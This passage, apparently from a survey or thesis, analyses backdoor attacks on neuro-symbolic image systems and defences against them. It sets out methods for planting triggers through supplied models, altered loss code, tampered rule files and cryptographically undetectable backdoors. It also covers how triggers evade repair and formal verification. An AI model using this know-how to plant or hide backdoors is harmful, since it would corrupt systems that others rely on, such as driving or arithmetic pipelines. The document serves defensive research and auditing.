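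Supplying a trained model should help most with faint triggers. In the addition task of Corallo and colleagues, the WaNet warp succeeded in the untargeted attack, where 90% of the poisoned labels were usable, but failed when the target was the sum 0 and only 10% were usable. A supplier could therefore probably raise the success rate for the sum 0 from 1% to its ceiling of about 10%.

The supplier can add further terms to hide the attack. One such term could move the internal representations of triggered pictures into the cluster of genuine 0s, so that they no longer form the separate cluster that Corallo and colleagues observed.

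### Triggers learned together with the model

Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, let a network design the triggers. In their Backdoor Generating Network, each round of training has four steps:

1. The classifier processes clean pictures, and the software calculates the ordinary loss.
2. The generator turns random numbers into triggers, and the software places them at random positions on the pictures.
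3. The classifier processes the triggered pictures, and a second loss measures how far its answers are from the target label.
4. Both losses update the classifier, while the generator learns which triggers work best.

The result is many triggers that differ in pattern and position, so a defender who finds one has not found the others. Salem and colleagues report a success rate of almost 100% on handwritten digits, faces and small photographs. On the photographs, the backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs was 92.1%, compared with 92.4% for a clean model. The attacker can also adapt the generator's loss to evade a particular defence.

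The simplest of their three attacks does not require control of training. Its triggers are random patterns at random positions, so a data provider could plant the backdoor by poisoning the training set. Joint training matters when the trigger has to adapt to the model. In the time-series experiments of Jiang and colleagues, for example, classifiers supplied by the attacker gave the attacker's answer more often than classifiers trained on poisoned data.

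The third attack is the most relevant to systems with rules. Its generator takes the target label as an additional input and produces a trigger for that label, so one model has a separate set of triggers for each label. In a digit reader, the attacker would have a trigger for every digit. To get a sum of 9, they would use a trigger for the digit 5 if the context is 4, or one for the digit 2 if the context is 7.

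The attack can then succeed in any context where some digit produces the target, so reachability, which assumes a single trigger, no longer limits the attack. The attacker has to know the context when choosing the trigger, but does not have to change the context.

A data provider could try the same thing by labeling each marked example with the answer that follows from the chosen digit and the actual context, so every label would be consistent with the rules. But the provider would have to divide the poisoned examples among ten triggers, while a model supplier can produce as many as are needed for training.

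### Altered training code

An attacker can influence training without running it. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attacker who alters only the code that calculates the loss, for example in a public software library. The victim runs this code on their own computers with clean data. During training, the code makes copies of the images with the trigger added, gives them new labels, calculates a second loss on them and combines it with the first. The attack is called "blind" because the attacker never sees the data or the finished model, so the code has to balance the two losses automatically.

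Inspecting the dataset does not reveal the attack, because the poisoned examples exist only in memory during training. The code can also make the poisoned labels depend on the image. In one experiment, a network read two-digit numbers correctly, but a trigger made it return the sum or the product of the two digits instead.

Altered code could act directly on a neuro-symbolic system's concepts. The software that evaluates the logic program already receives the network's probability for each digit, so a malicious version could add the second term of the objective above. The victim could supply the data, the rules and the hardware and still end up with a poisoned encoder. If the same library also evaluates the rules when the system is in use, the attacker may control the answers as well.

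### Changing the weights or the structure

Guo and colleagues mention attackers who edit the weights after training, but leave them out of their overview because this case is less common. Such an attacker has to change the network's behaviour on triggered inputs without affecting other inputs. The task is easier for someone who can also choose the network's structure. They can build the design that Gu and colleagues used to explain backdoors, in which a clean classifier and a trigger detector run side by side. The supplier trains or downloads a good digit reader and attaches a small detector that overrides the digit whenever it finds a particular pattern. This design needs no poisoned training data, although an expert who inspected the structure might question the extra branch.

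### What the neuro-symbolic experiments left out

No published experiment appears to have tested an attacker who controls the training of a neuro-symbolic system and supplies the trained model. Nguyen and Tran designed WaNet for an attacker who controls training, but Corallo and colleagues, like Hamar, use it only to poison data. Hamar limits the thesis to data poisoning because many other backdoor attacks require too much computation. The cases in which the rules defeated the warp are therefore not evidence that the rules would defeat the full WaNet attack.

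Becerra Merodio, Guranda and Chiru also poison only the data. Langeveld comes closest to testing a malicious supplier, because the attack is tuned to the victim's model, but does not change the training objective to plant the backdoor. Nobody appears to have tested an attack that tampers with the rules either.

What follows about supplied encoders and programs is therefore mostly a derivation from how these systems work, without measurements to confirm it.

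### An encoder that the victim combines with rules

Suppose that a company buys a digit reader and connects it to its own multiplication program. The reader receives only the picture, and the context comes from a source the attacker cannot influence. Let z(x) be the digit that the reader reports for picture x when the trigger is present. If the context is independent of the picture, the share of inputs that receive the target is

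Σ_x P(x) · Pr_c[K(z(x), c) = y_t]

As with poisoned data, this is an average of shares that can't exceed the reachability R(y_t), so the average can't exceed it either.

The argument applies however the attacker produced the reader, whether through poisoned data, a custom objective, a learned trigger or edited weights. A supplier can reach the ceiling more reliably than a data provider but can't raise it with a single trigger.

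The exception for networks that spread their probability over several concepts still applies, and a supplier can exploit it more easily by training the network directly to do this. Spreading the probability doesn't help in one-picture addition, because each context needs a different digit and only one digit can be the most probable.

The context must also be independent of the digit in the picture. If pictures of 3s usually came with the context 8, a reader could recognise the 3 and report a wrong digit that gives the target when combined with an 8. The formula for the attack success rate itself introduces a slight dependence, because it leaves out inputs whose correct answer is already the target. With the sum 9 as the target, a reader that always reports a 0 succeeds on 9 of the 90 remaining combinations of digit and context. A reader that turns each digit into the next one, with 9 becoming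 0, succeeds on 10 of the 90, a rate of 11.1%, which is slightly above the reachability of 10%.

In the clothing task, the context also depends on the picture, because the correct class has to be compatible with the context. Knowing more about the context would not help the attacker find a better concept, because only the concept "bag" leads to the answer "bag".

### When the encoder can see the context

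The limit no longer holds if the context appears in the picture that the encoder receives. For example, a form might have a handwritten digit next to a printed number. The victim uses trusted software to read the printed number and the supplied encoder to read the digit, but sends the whole form to both. The encoder can then read the printed number too and output whichever digit leads to the target. For a target product of 24, this raises the limit from 10% to 40%. The victim could prevent this by cropping the picture so that the encoder receives only the handwritten digit.

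If the supplied encoder reads both numbers, the attacker can falsify both. To produce 24, the encoder outputs a 3 and an 8 regardless of what is written on the form. The ceiling is then 1 for any answer that the rules allow for some pair of concepts, and 0 for the rest. The 37 whole numbers from 0 to 81 that are products of two digits become fully reachable, whereas only the product 0 was fully reachable with a trusted context.

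The driving task works this way because all 21 concepts come from a single picture. The rules can exclude a target completely, but they don't limit how often an attacker can produce a target they allow.

### When several inputs carry triggers

In the usual version of digit addition, the system receives two pictures, and the same encoder reads each one separately. If only one picture carries the trigger, the digit in the other acts as the context, and the limit still applies. If both carry triggers, the attacker can use one trigger for a 3 and another for an 8 to get the product 24 every time.

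It might seem that a single trigger on both pictures could produce only squares, because the encoder would read the same digit twice. A system like DeepProbLog has a weakness here, because it works with probabilities. Suppose the encoder gives every triggered picture a probability of 0.5 of being a 3 and 0.5 of being an 8. The possible products are then

P(9) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

P(24) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

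P(64) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The system returns the most probable answer, 24. The same method works for any sum or product of two digits. A victim could block this trick by choosing the most probable digit for each picture before applying the rules, but the system would then ignore the network's uncertainty on ordinary inputs too.

The table gives the resulting ceilings for digits and contexts that are all equally common.

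| Situation | Sum 13 | Product 24 | Product 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, encoder sees only its own picture | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| One trigger per digit, attacker knows the context | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Encoder sees the context in the picture | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both pictures carry triggers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker also writes the program | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Corallo and colleagues tested only the first situation and left attacks on several inputs to future work. Guranda and Chiru marked both pictures, but in Logic Tensor Networks. A split of this kind may have occurred in Guranda's experiment in which the system often returned the attacker's sum without ever reading the target digit.

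### An encoder that the victim fine-tunes

Many buyers will train a supplied encoder further to adapt it to their own images or teach it new concepts. They may keep the encoder fixed and train only a new last layer, or they may update all the weights.

Abad and colleagues offer a useful way to think about the first case. A trigger shifts a picture's features, the numbers that enter the last layer, in roughly one direction d. They estimate this direction by subtracting the average features of clean pictures from those of triggered pictures:

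d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

In a backdoored network, the last layer gives features in this direction a large positive weight for the target label. A victim who replaces the last layer removes that weight, but the encoder still produces the shift.

The shift's effect on the new layer's output depends on where it moves the picture's features. Each step of ordinary training changes the new layer's weights for concept k by a multiple of (p_k − q_k) φ(x), where φ(x) are the features of a training picture, p_k is the predicted probability and q_k is the desired one. If the features of the clean pictures have no component in direction d, training never changes the weights in that direction, and the trigger's effect depends on the weights' random starting values. The attacker gains more control by giving triggered pictures features that resemble those of genuine examples of some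 class. For example, if triggered 3s have features like those of 0s, a new layer that learns to recognise 0s will also classify the triggered 3s as 0s.

When all the weights can change, training on clean data still doesn't directly penalize the backdoor, because the trigger never appears in that data. If the encoder already reads most pictures correctly, the loss is low and training changes the encoder little. A backdoor may still weaken as the weights change, especially if the new task differs greatly from the old one.

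Gu and colleagues gave early evidence that backdoors can survive a change of task. They trained a backdoored network on American traffic signs, kept its early layers and retrained the later ones on clean pictures of Swedish signs. When the trigger was present, the retrained network's accuracy fell by 25% on average. Increasing the weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger strengthened the effect but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean pictures. The Swedish network had different classes, so the trigger caused errors but no longer led to an answer the attacker had chosen. A symbolic program offers little protection against such errors when most wrong concepts lead to some permitted answer, as they do in addition.

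In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed an attack that keeps its target across tasks. The attacker poisons a network that classifies whole pictures, and the victim fine-tunes it to locate and outline individual objects. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary backdoors tend to stop working after such a change. First, the new task relies on different high-level features, so the trigger may no longer affect the fine-tuned model. Second, ordinary poisoning trains the network to respond to the trigger together with its background, while an object detector has to respond to the trigger alone.

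Liu and colleagues give the trigger a texture typical of the target class, since networks use textures in many tasks. They also train the network on the trigger without a clean picture behind it. After fine-tuning, the model draws a false box around the trigger and labels it as the target object. They report that this worked for object detection, segmentation and three-dimensional detection for driving.

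An attack like this would suit a driving system whose rules act on detected objects. A roadside trigger could make the detector report a pedestrian who isn't there, and the car, correctly following its rules, would stop. Liu and colleagues also consider an attacker who does not train the original network but downloads a clean public model, fine-tunes it on a few poisoned pictures and publishes the result on a website that resembles the original one.

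In a 2026 study by Abad and colleagues, the victims fine-tune the model specifically to remove a backdoor. The study tested four attacks, including BadNets and WaNet, on two kinds of image network and three collections of photographs. The defences reduced the original trigger's success rate to the level of random guessing, so further training with the right data can disable a known trigger. But other, visibly different triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

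These alternative triggers are perturbations calculated for each picture. The search increases the probability of the target label and pushes the picture's features in direction d. It requires the repaired model's gradients and knowledge of the original trigger. Abad and colleagues argue from the features' alignment with d that the triggers exploit what remains of the backdoor. But a similar search can produce adversarial examples for a network that never had a backdoor, so the 90% success rate is most informative when compared with that of the same search on a clean network.

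Neither study included rules, so they don't show how often a backdoor would survive fine-tuning through a symbolic program. If one does survive, the same reachability limit applies as long as the victim's program is intact and the fine-tuned encoder still receives only its own picture.

### A complete system with its program

A supplier who also provides the program can choose which answers are possible. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Parmar, 2026) describes neuro-symbolic systems as having several layers open to attack. Corallo and colleagues list these layers as neural perception, symbolic knowledge, reasoning, orchestration and data, and note that the analysis does not include experiments. By this division, a buyer who checks the rule file has examined only the symbolic knowledge. If the supplier's own software evaluates the rules, it could return a different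 answer from the one the file implies.

A false rule, such as one that makes 3 times 8 equal 25, would be easy to notice, but a supplier could make subtler changes. In the clothing program, each class has a season and a part of the body. Ankle boots are compatible with five of the ten contexts, which gives them an estimated reachability of 0.5. Suppose the supplier changes one fact so that ankle boots suit every season. If the program assigns sandals, sneakers and ankle boots to the same part of the body, ankle boots become compatible with all seven classes assigned to other parts, and the estimate rises to 0.7. The new fact looks reasonable, and because it only permits more combinations, it would probably have little effect on clean accuracy.

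The supplier could also alter the driving program, which derives "forward" when there is a reason to go, no reason to stop and no conflict between the two. If the supplier removed the last two conditions, any reason to go would be enough. Scenes with only reasons to go, or only reasons to stop, would give the same result as before. The trigger would then only have to make the network report a false reason to go. The concept record could still correctly list the obstacle ahead, whereas under the original rules the network would also have to miss it.

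A reviewer might not notice the missing conditions, because even an unpoisoned program can be harder to follow than it looks. The published driving program has about twenty rules, and two of them, one for stopping and one for not moving, can never apply. Both require a reason to go, a reason to stop and no conflict, but another rule derives a conflict whenever both reasons are present. The printed rules therefore derive neither "forward" nor "stop" when a scene contains both reasons. Hamar's larger sets contained about 300 and 500 rules, and few buyers would check that many by hand.

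The supplier can also split the backdoor between the network and the program. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about 2.1 million possible combinations, many of which never occur in real traffic. The supplier could train the network to output one of these unused combinations when the trigger is present, and add a rule to the program that returns the attacker's answer only for that combination. Neither part would behave suspiciously on ordinary inputs. The attack resembles CAT, the attack on concept bottleneck models, except that the attacker writes the association between the combination and the answer into the program instead of training it.

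A buyer who runs a trusted copy of the program on trusted software prevents all of these attacks and faces only the risks of a supplied encoder.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A buyer might hope to find a backdoor by examining the encoder closely enough. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that this can be infeasible. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model h̃ from a clean model h noticeably better than guessing:

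|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

Here D is any test whose running time grows at most polynomially with the security parameter n, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. The term negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n.

They give two constructions with different guarantees. The first adds a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The modified model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If so, it gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves like the original. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs can't feasibly find an input on which the two models differ. This guarantee doesn't cover a buyer who reads the model's code, where the signature check might be visible.

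The second construction withstands inspection of the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple models. One is a classifier based on random Fourier features, which computes many cosines of random combinations of the pixels and trains only a final layer. The supplier draws the random combinations from a distribution that looks ordinary but hides a secret direction, then trains the final layer honestly on clean data. A small change to the picture in the secret direction reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the classification. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is computationally hard. A similar construction for networks with one layer of random neurons assumes that it is hard to detect a sparse pattern in noisy data.

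The deep image networks in the neuro-symbolic experiments belong to neither family. The theorem shows that testing their inputs and outputs cannot rule out a backdoor, but it does not show that inspecting their weights must fail. It also does not imply that ordinary backdoors, such as those planted with a white square, are hard to find.

A buyer can't detect the backdoor in the first construction by reading the concepts as long as no input carries the trigger. The concepts are the encoder's outputs, and they match the clean encoder's on every input the buyer can feasibly find. But once the attacker uses the backdoor, the wrong concept appears in the record, and a person who compares it with the picture may notice. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns detection by someone who has never seen a triggered input.

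The theorem doesn't weaken the rules either. Even an undetectable backdoor in a digit reader can't make a trusted program return the product 13. The buyer can also check a small program completely. The multiplication program has only 100 combinations of digit and context, and a computer can check all 2.1 million in the driving program.

A buyer who can use the system only through the supplier's online interface has neither advantage. The supplier could put the signature check after the symbolic program, where it would override the program's answer regardless of the rules, and could display a concept record that matches the altered answer. Such a system could return 25 for 3 times 8, and tests on ordinary inputs would not reveal this.

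## What the victim can check

A victim who holds the training data can search it for altered examples, but one who holds only the finished model has to look for the backdoor's effects. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors evade every efficient test. In a neuro-symbolic system, the victim usually also has the rules and can compare them with the labels in the data, the concepts the network outputs and the answers an attacker might want.

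### Running the rules over the labels

In the one-picture arithmetic tasks, the program determines every clean label, so a label that no digit can produce in its context must be the result of an error or tampering. The attacks of Corallo and colleagues would have left many such labels among the roughly 4,800 examples they altered. When the target was the sum 0, about 4,320 examples had a context other than 0 and therefore an impossible label. The untargeted attack on multiplication would have left about as many impossible labels, and the untargeted attack on addition would have left about 480. The attack that targeted the product 0 would have left none.

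Deleting the records with impossible sums would not remove the backdoor from DeepProbLog. It learns nothing from impossible labels, so those records are harmless, and the 480 harmful records for the sum 0 would stay in the data. Deleting the impossible records would help a plain network more, because it can learn from every altered example. The poisoning ratio would fall from 10% to about 1%, a level at which the attack failed in the ratio test. For DeepProbLog, the check is more useful for detecting the attack, since thousands of impossible sums are reason to stop trusting the supplier.

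A human reviewer can also use the rules to choose which records to check. If the product is 0 and the context is not, the picture has to show a 0. With 10% of the data poisoned towards the product 0, nearly half of the records with that product and a nonzero context would show some other digit. A reviewer who checked five of these records would have a 96% chance of finding a false label, compared with about 80% for 20 records drawn from the whole dataset.

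### Clusters in the network's representations

Altered examples with plausible labels may still stand out inside the network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, describe several detectors that rely on this. One of them, activation clustering, works as follows:

1. The victim trains a network on the suspect data.
2. The victim runs every training picture through the network and records the activations of a late layer.
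3. The software sorts the pictures by label and reduces the activations within each label to a few main components.
4. It splits each group into two clusters. If they are clearly separate, the label is probably the attacker's target, and one of the clusters contains the altered pictures.
5. The victim removes those pictures and repairs or retrains the network.

The method depends on the network giving clean and altered pictures the same label for different reasons. Some attackers try to make that difference harder to detect. In three backdoored classes that Wang and colleagues examined, even a classifier trained on pictures correctly marked as clean or altered could tell them apart with only 68% to 77% accuracy. Their method, which looks for less obvious structure in the activations, found more than 90% of the infected classes and 95% of the altered examples.

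More recent results suggest that ordinary triggers still leave clusters. Huang and colleagues detected such outliers in CLIP in 2025, and Corallo and colleagues plotted a separate cluster in DeepProbLog's encoder in 2026. But Corallo and colleagues already knew which pictures carried the trigger and did not run a detector.

Activation clustering would also need a change to work on DeepProbLog. The victim would have to sort the pictures by the digit the network predicts instead of by the answer, because clean examples with the product 0 include all ten digits and form many clusters even without an attack. If the attack on the product 0 succeeded, about half of the training pictures that the network classified as 0 would carry the mark, so the two clusters should be easy to see.

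### Measuring how much poison the training tolerates

A victim who trains the model can also attack it as a test. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov poison their own data with a very large trigger, covering 5% to 10% of each input, and raise the share of poisoned data until the backdoor's success rises rapidly. They argue that any realistic backdoor uses a smaller trigger, is harder to learn and therefore needs more poisoned data. If the test backdoor starts to work when 2% of the data is poisoned, and no contributor supplies more than 0.5%, a single dishonest contributor should fail. The method assumes that only the data, and not the training process, may be compromised. It helps little when one supplier provides the whole dataset.

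For DeepProbLog, the tester should count how often the trigger changes the predicted digit, because the rules alone could explain a low success rate on the final answer. The test should also use a target such as the product 0, for which no altered example is wasted. Otherwise the training would look more resistant to the attack than it is.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed the test for engineers who can't rebuild their training software, which many other defences require them to do. One defence in their comparison slows training by a factor of 3 to 12, and another needs 1,000 separately trained models. The extra computing time matters less for small neuro-symbolic systems, since at five minutes per run a single graphics card could train 1,000 models in about three and a half days.

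### A defence against false concept labels

*Guarding the Gate* proposes ConceptGuard, a defence that protects concept bottleneck models from attackers who supply false concept and class labels. The victim, who does the training, uses it to group the concepts by the meaning of their names, so "white wing" and "black wing" might end up together. A separate classifier is then trained on each group, and the classifiers vote on the final class. A trigger made of several concepts may be split between groups, which weakens its link with the target class, and classifiers whose groups contain no part of the trigger can outvote the rest.

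The tests used the CAT attack and its stronger version, CAT+, with 5% of the data poisoned. The tests on bird photographs used four groups of concepts and a trigger of 20 concepts, and those on animal photographs used six groups and a trigger of 17.

| Data | Attack | Success without ConceptGuard | Success with ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | CAT | 44.7% | 11.6% |
| Birds | CAT+ | 89.7% | 17.2% |
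| Animals | CAT | 48.2% | 13.7% |
| Animals | CAT+ | 63.8% | 9.2% |

The defence did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures, but how well it works depends on the number of groups. On the animal photographs, CAT succeeded 48.8% of the time with four groups, and CAT+ succeeded 67.5% of the time with five, both slightly more often than without any defence. A victim who doesn't know the attack can't tell in advance which number will work.

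ConceptGuard also comes with a mathematical guarantee. If N_y classifiers vote for the winning class y and N_l for another class l, no trigger can change the result as long as its number of concepts is at most

( N_y − max_{l ≠ y} (N_l + 1[y > l]) ) / 2

The bracket equals 1 when a tie would go to class l. Even if all the classifiers agree, the guarantee covers at most two trigger concepts when there are four groups and three when there are six. The triggers in the tests were far larger, so the guarantee doesn't explain the lower success rates measured there.

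ConceptGuard doesn't apply to a fixed symbolic program, because it protects the learned step from concepts to class, which such a program replaces. It doesn't change the network that predicts the concepts, so it wouldn't cover a white square that makes this network misclassify a digit. The neuro-symbolic defences for traffic signs and event detection that Corallo and colleagues cite assume a different attacker, who alters inputs only after training.

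### Reconstructing the trigger

A victim who doesn't have the training data can try to work out the trigger from the model. For each class, Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues summarise, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every picture to that class. These patterns have to be fairly large in a clean model, but a small patch is enough for the target class in a backdoored one, so a class with an unusually small pattern is suspect. The search is slow when there are many classes, works less well for large triggers and relies on the trigger affecting pictures of every class.

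In a neuro-symbolic system, the victim should search for a trigger on the concepts, because a search on the answers could miss the backdoor. If the target is the sum 9, for example, even a perfect trigger produces it in only one context out of ten, so no pattern would send every input to 9. An untargeted attack that turns each digit into the next one would probably escape both searches, because its trigger has no single target digit.

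A 2026 experiment by Abad and colleagues shows that the search also has to be aimed at a class. They altered pictures slightly to make backdoored networks misclassify them, without specifying which wrong class the networks should choose. The networks seldom chose the attacker's target, and did so only 1% of the time in one WaNet experiment. When they aimed the search at the target, it succeeded on 97% to 99% of small photographs for three of the four attacks. They did not try other classes for comparison, so it is unclear whether a victim who did not know the target could have recognised it this way.

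### Pruning and retraining

A victim who suspects a backdoor can try to repair the model by pruning it. This method relies on Gu and colleagues' finding that some neurons respond mainly to the trigger. The victim runs clean pictures through the network, removes the least active neurons, and stops when accuracy on clean pictures begins to fall. A short round of training on clean data then restores the lost accuracy.

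BAN, a more recent method, keeps the neurons and retrains them. It adds noise chosen to do as much damage as possible to the neurons. In a backdoored network, this noise tends to push predictions towards the target, while noise in ordinary neurons lowers accuracy more evenly. BAN trains the network on clean pictures with the noise present until the pull towards the target weakens. Abad and colleagues ran it for ten epochs with clean data equal to 5% of the training set.

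They also tested Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which trains the suspect network for ten epochs to focus on the same parts of each picture as a clean teacher network. The teacher had trained on the whole unpoisoned dataset. This favours the defence, because a victim with that much clean data could use the teacher and discard the suspect network.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Both methods appeared to work. The networks sorted small photographs into ten classes, so a trigger with no effect should produce the target about 10% of the time, and after the repair most of the original triggers did little better. Abad and colleagues then searched the repaired networks for *alternative triggers*, the picture-by-picture changes described earlier. For each picture x, the search increases

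J(x) = −CE(f(x), y_t) + β ⟨φ(x), d⟩

The first term rewards a high probability of the target y_t (CE is the usual classification loss). The second term, weighted by β, rewards moving the picture's features φ(x) in the direction d in which the original trigger shifts them. The search takes up to 200 small steps and keeps each pixel's change within a fixed limit.

| Original attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
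|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Input-Aware uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each picture. The alternative triggers succeeded 63% to 87% of the time, less than the figure of over 90% that Abad and colleagues give in their summary of the defences.

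In a third repair, a victim who has already recovered the original trigger adds it to training pictures, keeps their correct labels and trains the model for five more epochs. This made the original trigger harmless in most cases, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective. Retraining with alternative triggers did not help much either. On the ten-class photographs, the alternative triggers for BadNets, WaNet and Blend still succeeded more than 95% of the time afterwards.

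Abad and colleagues conclude that a repair has to remove the network's sensitivity to the direction d, and that suppressing one trigger is not enough. Their experiment shows that a low success rate for the known trigger doesn't prove a model safe. Some of the alternative triggers may be ordinary adversarial examples unrelated to the poisoning. They tested clean networks with the original triggers, but do not report running the search for alternatives on those networks.

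A victim can run the same search on the repaired network and on a network known to be clean. If the suspected target is much easier to reach in the repaired network, the repair may not have removed the backdoor.

### Computing reachability in advance

A victim can compute reachability, the largest share of inputs for which one fixed concept gives the target, without a trained model. Corallo and colleagues propose doing this for every possible answer before deployment. For the multiplication task, the victim fills in a table of 100 products and estimates how often each context occurs. The victim can then identify the answers that are both easy to reach and harmful.

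Reachability assumes a single trigger and a network that can't see the context, so an audit should also include the looser ceiling for each answer, which is the share of contexts in which *any* concept gives it. The sum 9, for example, has a reachability of 0.1 but a looser ceiling of 1. The victim should list the contexts in which a harmful answer is possible, because an attacker may be able to wait for one of them.

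For driving, the audit is just a list of the actions the rules permit. Four yes-or-no actions give 16 combinations, and the rules exclude the four that contain both "forward" and "stop". The rules don't restrict the remaining combinations, of which there are up to 12, including "forward" on its own. The audit is useful if the victim learns from it that the rules offer no protection against the most dangerous attack.

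Low reachability does not rule out untargeted attacks. To assess these, the victim can calculate how often a wrong concept leads to a wrong answer. This always happens when the task is addition, and it happens when the task is multiplication unless the context is 0.

### Adding trusted context

If an audit finds a dangerous target, the victim may be able to add trusted constraints that rule it out. Corallo and colleagues suggest this as future work but have not tested it.

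Suppose the program in the multiplication task also receives, from a separate, reliable source, whether the digit is odd or even, and rejects any digit that doesn't match. The attacker's trigger makes the network read every picture as a 0. Of the 81 combinations of digit and context whose correct product is not 0, 45 have an odd digit, so the program rejects the 0 and uses the most probable odd digit instead. The attack can succeed only in the other 36, so its maximum success rate drops from 100% to 44%.

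The extra fact would also block the untargeted attack that turns each digit into the next one, since that attack always changes whether the digit is odd or even. An attacker who knew about the check could change a 3 into a 5 instead. More context would block more of these substitutions, but context that fully determined the digit would make the picture unnecessary. The context also has to come from a source the attacker can't reach.

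### A second reading of the concepts

The concepts have plain meanings, so a person or another network can check them. If the checker and the system disagreed about a digit, that would be a warning. This comparison works even when the false digit is consistent with every rule, but only if the input carries the trigger.

A second network used to check the first must not share its training data, encoder or supplier, or it may have learned the same backdoor. The two networks will also disagree on some clean images. If each reads 98.8% of digits correctly, roughly the clean accuracy of DeepProbLog on addition, they could disagree on up to 2.4% of clean inputs, or up to 240 false alarms in 10,000. If ten more inputs carried a trigger, a person would have to look at up to about 250 images to find them. That is feasible when the images can be reviewed later, but not when a moving car has to act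 on them immediately.

### Logging rule violations

A system like DeepProbLog never returns an answer that breaks its rules, so a log of its answers would contain no violations. The useful record is of what the network proposed and the program rejected. For the clothing task, the victim could log the rejected probability

V(x, c) = 1 − Σ_z p(z | x) R(z, c)

where R(z, c) is 1 if class z is compatible with the context c and 0 otherwise.

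If a picture of a T-shirt contains a trigger for "bag" and the context is also a bag, the network might give "bag" a probability of 0.98 and "T-shirt" 0.02. The rules don't allow two bags together, so the program rejects "bag" and returns "T-shirt". The answer is correct, so nobody looking at it would suspect an attack. But the log contains a rejected probability of 0.98 for a picture that clearly shows a T-shirt. On a clean picture, the true class is always compatible with the context, so the rejected probability should be close to 0 unless the network has made an ordinary mistake. If the program rejects "bag" in several entries like this, the victim could identify "bag" as the target and find the trigger in the pictures.

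When Corallo and colleagues used "bag" as the target, the attack failed on every test input whose context was a bag, about 18% of the total. At that rate, an attacker who used the trigger ten times without knowing the context would have a more than 85% chance of leaving at least one entry, while one who could see the context would avoid using the trigger when it was a bag.

The same log doesn't help with addition. In the earlier example, the trigger made the network read a 5 as a 7, so the program added 7 to the context 8 and returned 15 instead of 13. Any digit can be added to 8, so the program rejects nothing and the log shows a violation of 0, as it would for a real 7. Failed attacks don't show up in the log either. If the attacker wants the sum 9 but the context is 6, a trigger that makes the network read a 5 produces 11, which is wrong but breaks no rule. The victim can notice failed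 attempts in the log only if the rules forbid some concepts in some contexts, so low reachability alone doesn't guarantee it.

Systems trained with semantic loss can still produce outputs that break their rules, and a monitor can check for these violations directly. The monitor will raise many false alarms if the system often breaks rules without an attack. In the shortest-path task of Xu and colleagues, about 30% of outputs broke the rules even with semantic loss.

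### What formal verification covers

Formal verification offers proof where the other checks offer evidence. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, developed a method for systems that, like DeepProbLog, pass a network's probabilities through a circuit of rules. For a given input x, they try to prove that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

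In words, no change of at most ε to each pixel alters the result. The software replaces each pixel with a range of values and calculates the range that each layer of the network, and then each step of the circuit, could produce. In one of their examples, a car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and must either brake or accelerate. The probability that the outputs obey these rules is

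p = p(brake) + p(accelerate) · (1 − p(red light)) · (1 − p(car in front))

If small changes to the picture can't push p(brake) below 0.6, p can't fall below 0.6 either. Since 0.6 is above the 0.5 threshold, the system passes for this picture.

Calculating exact ranges would require checking up to 2ⁿ combinations for n network outputs, so Manginas and colleagues calculate approximate ranges, which are never too narrow but may be too wide. A pass is therefore a proof, but a failure may only mean that the ranges were too wide. On real driving footage, the check took about 0.09 seconds per picture.

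| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Pictures that passed |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

The proof covers only small changes to a clean picture. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the largest change it covers, ε, is about 0.001, or roughly a quarter of one step on the usual 256-step scale. A white square on a black background changes its pixels by 1, a thousand times as much. An attacker who chooses the trigger before training can choose one well outside the proof's range, so a backdoored network could pass the check for every clean picture and still respond to the square. Raising ε far enough to include the square would not help, because the range would then also include changes that turn a 3 into an 8, for which the network's answer should change.

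The driving test has another gap. Even if it covered every possible picture, it would prove only that the outputs obey the rules, not that they are true. Suppose a trigger makes the networks output "no red light", "no car in front" and "accelerate" when the light is red. Then p = 0 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so the outputs obey the rules, but the car drives through the red light.
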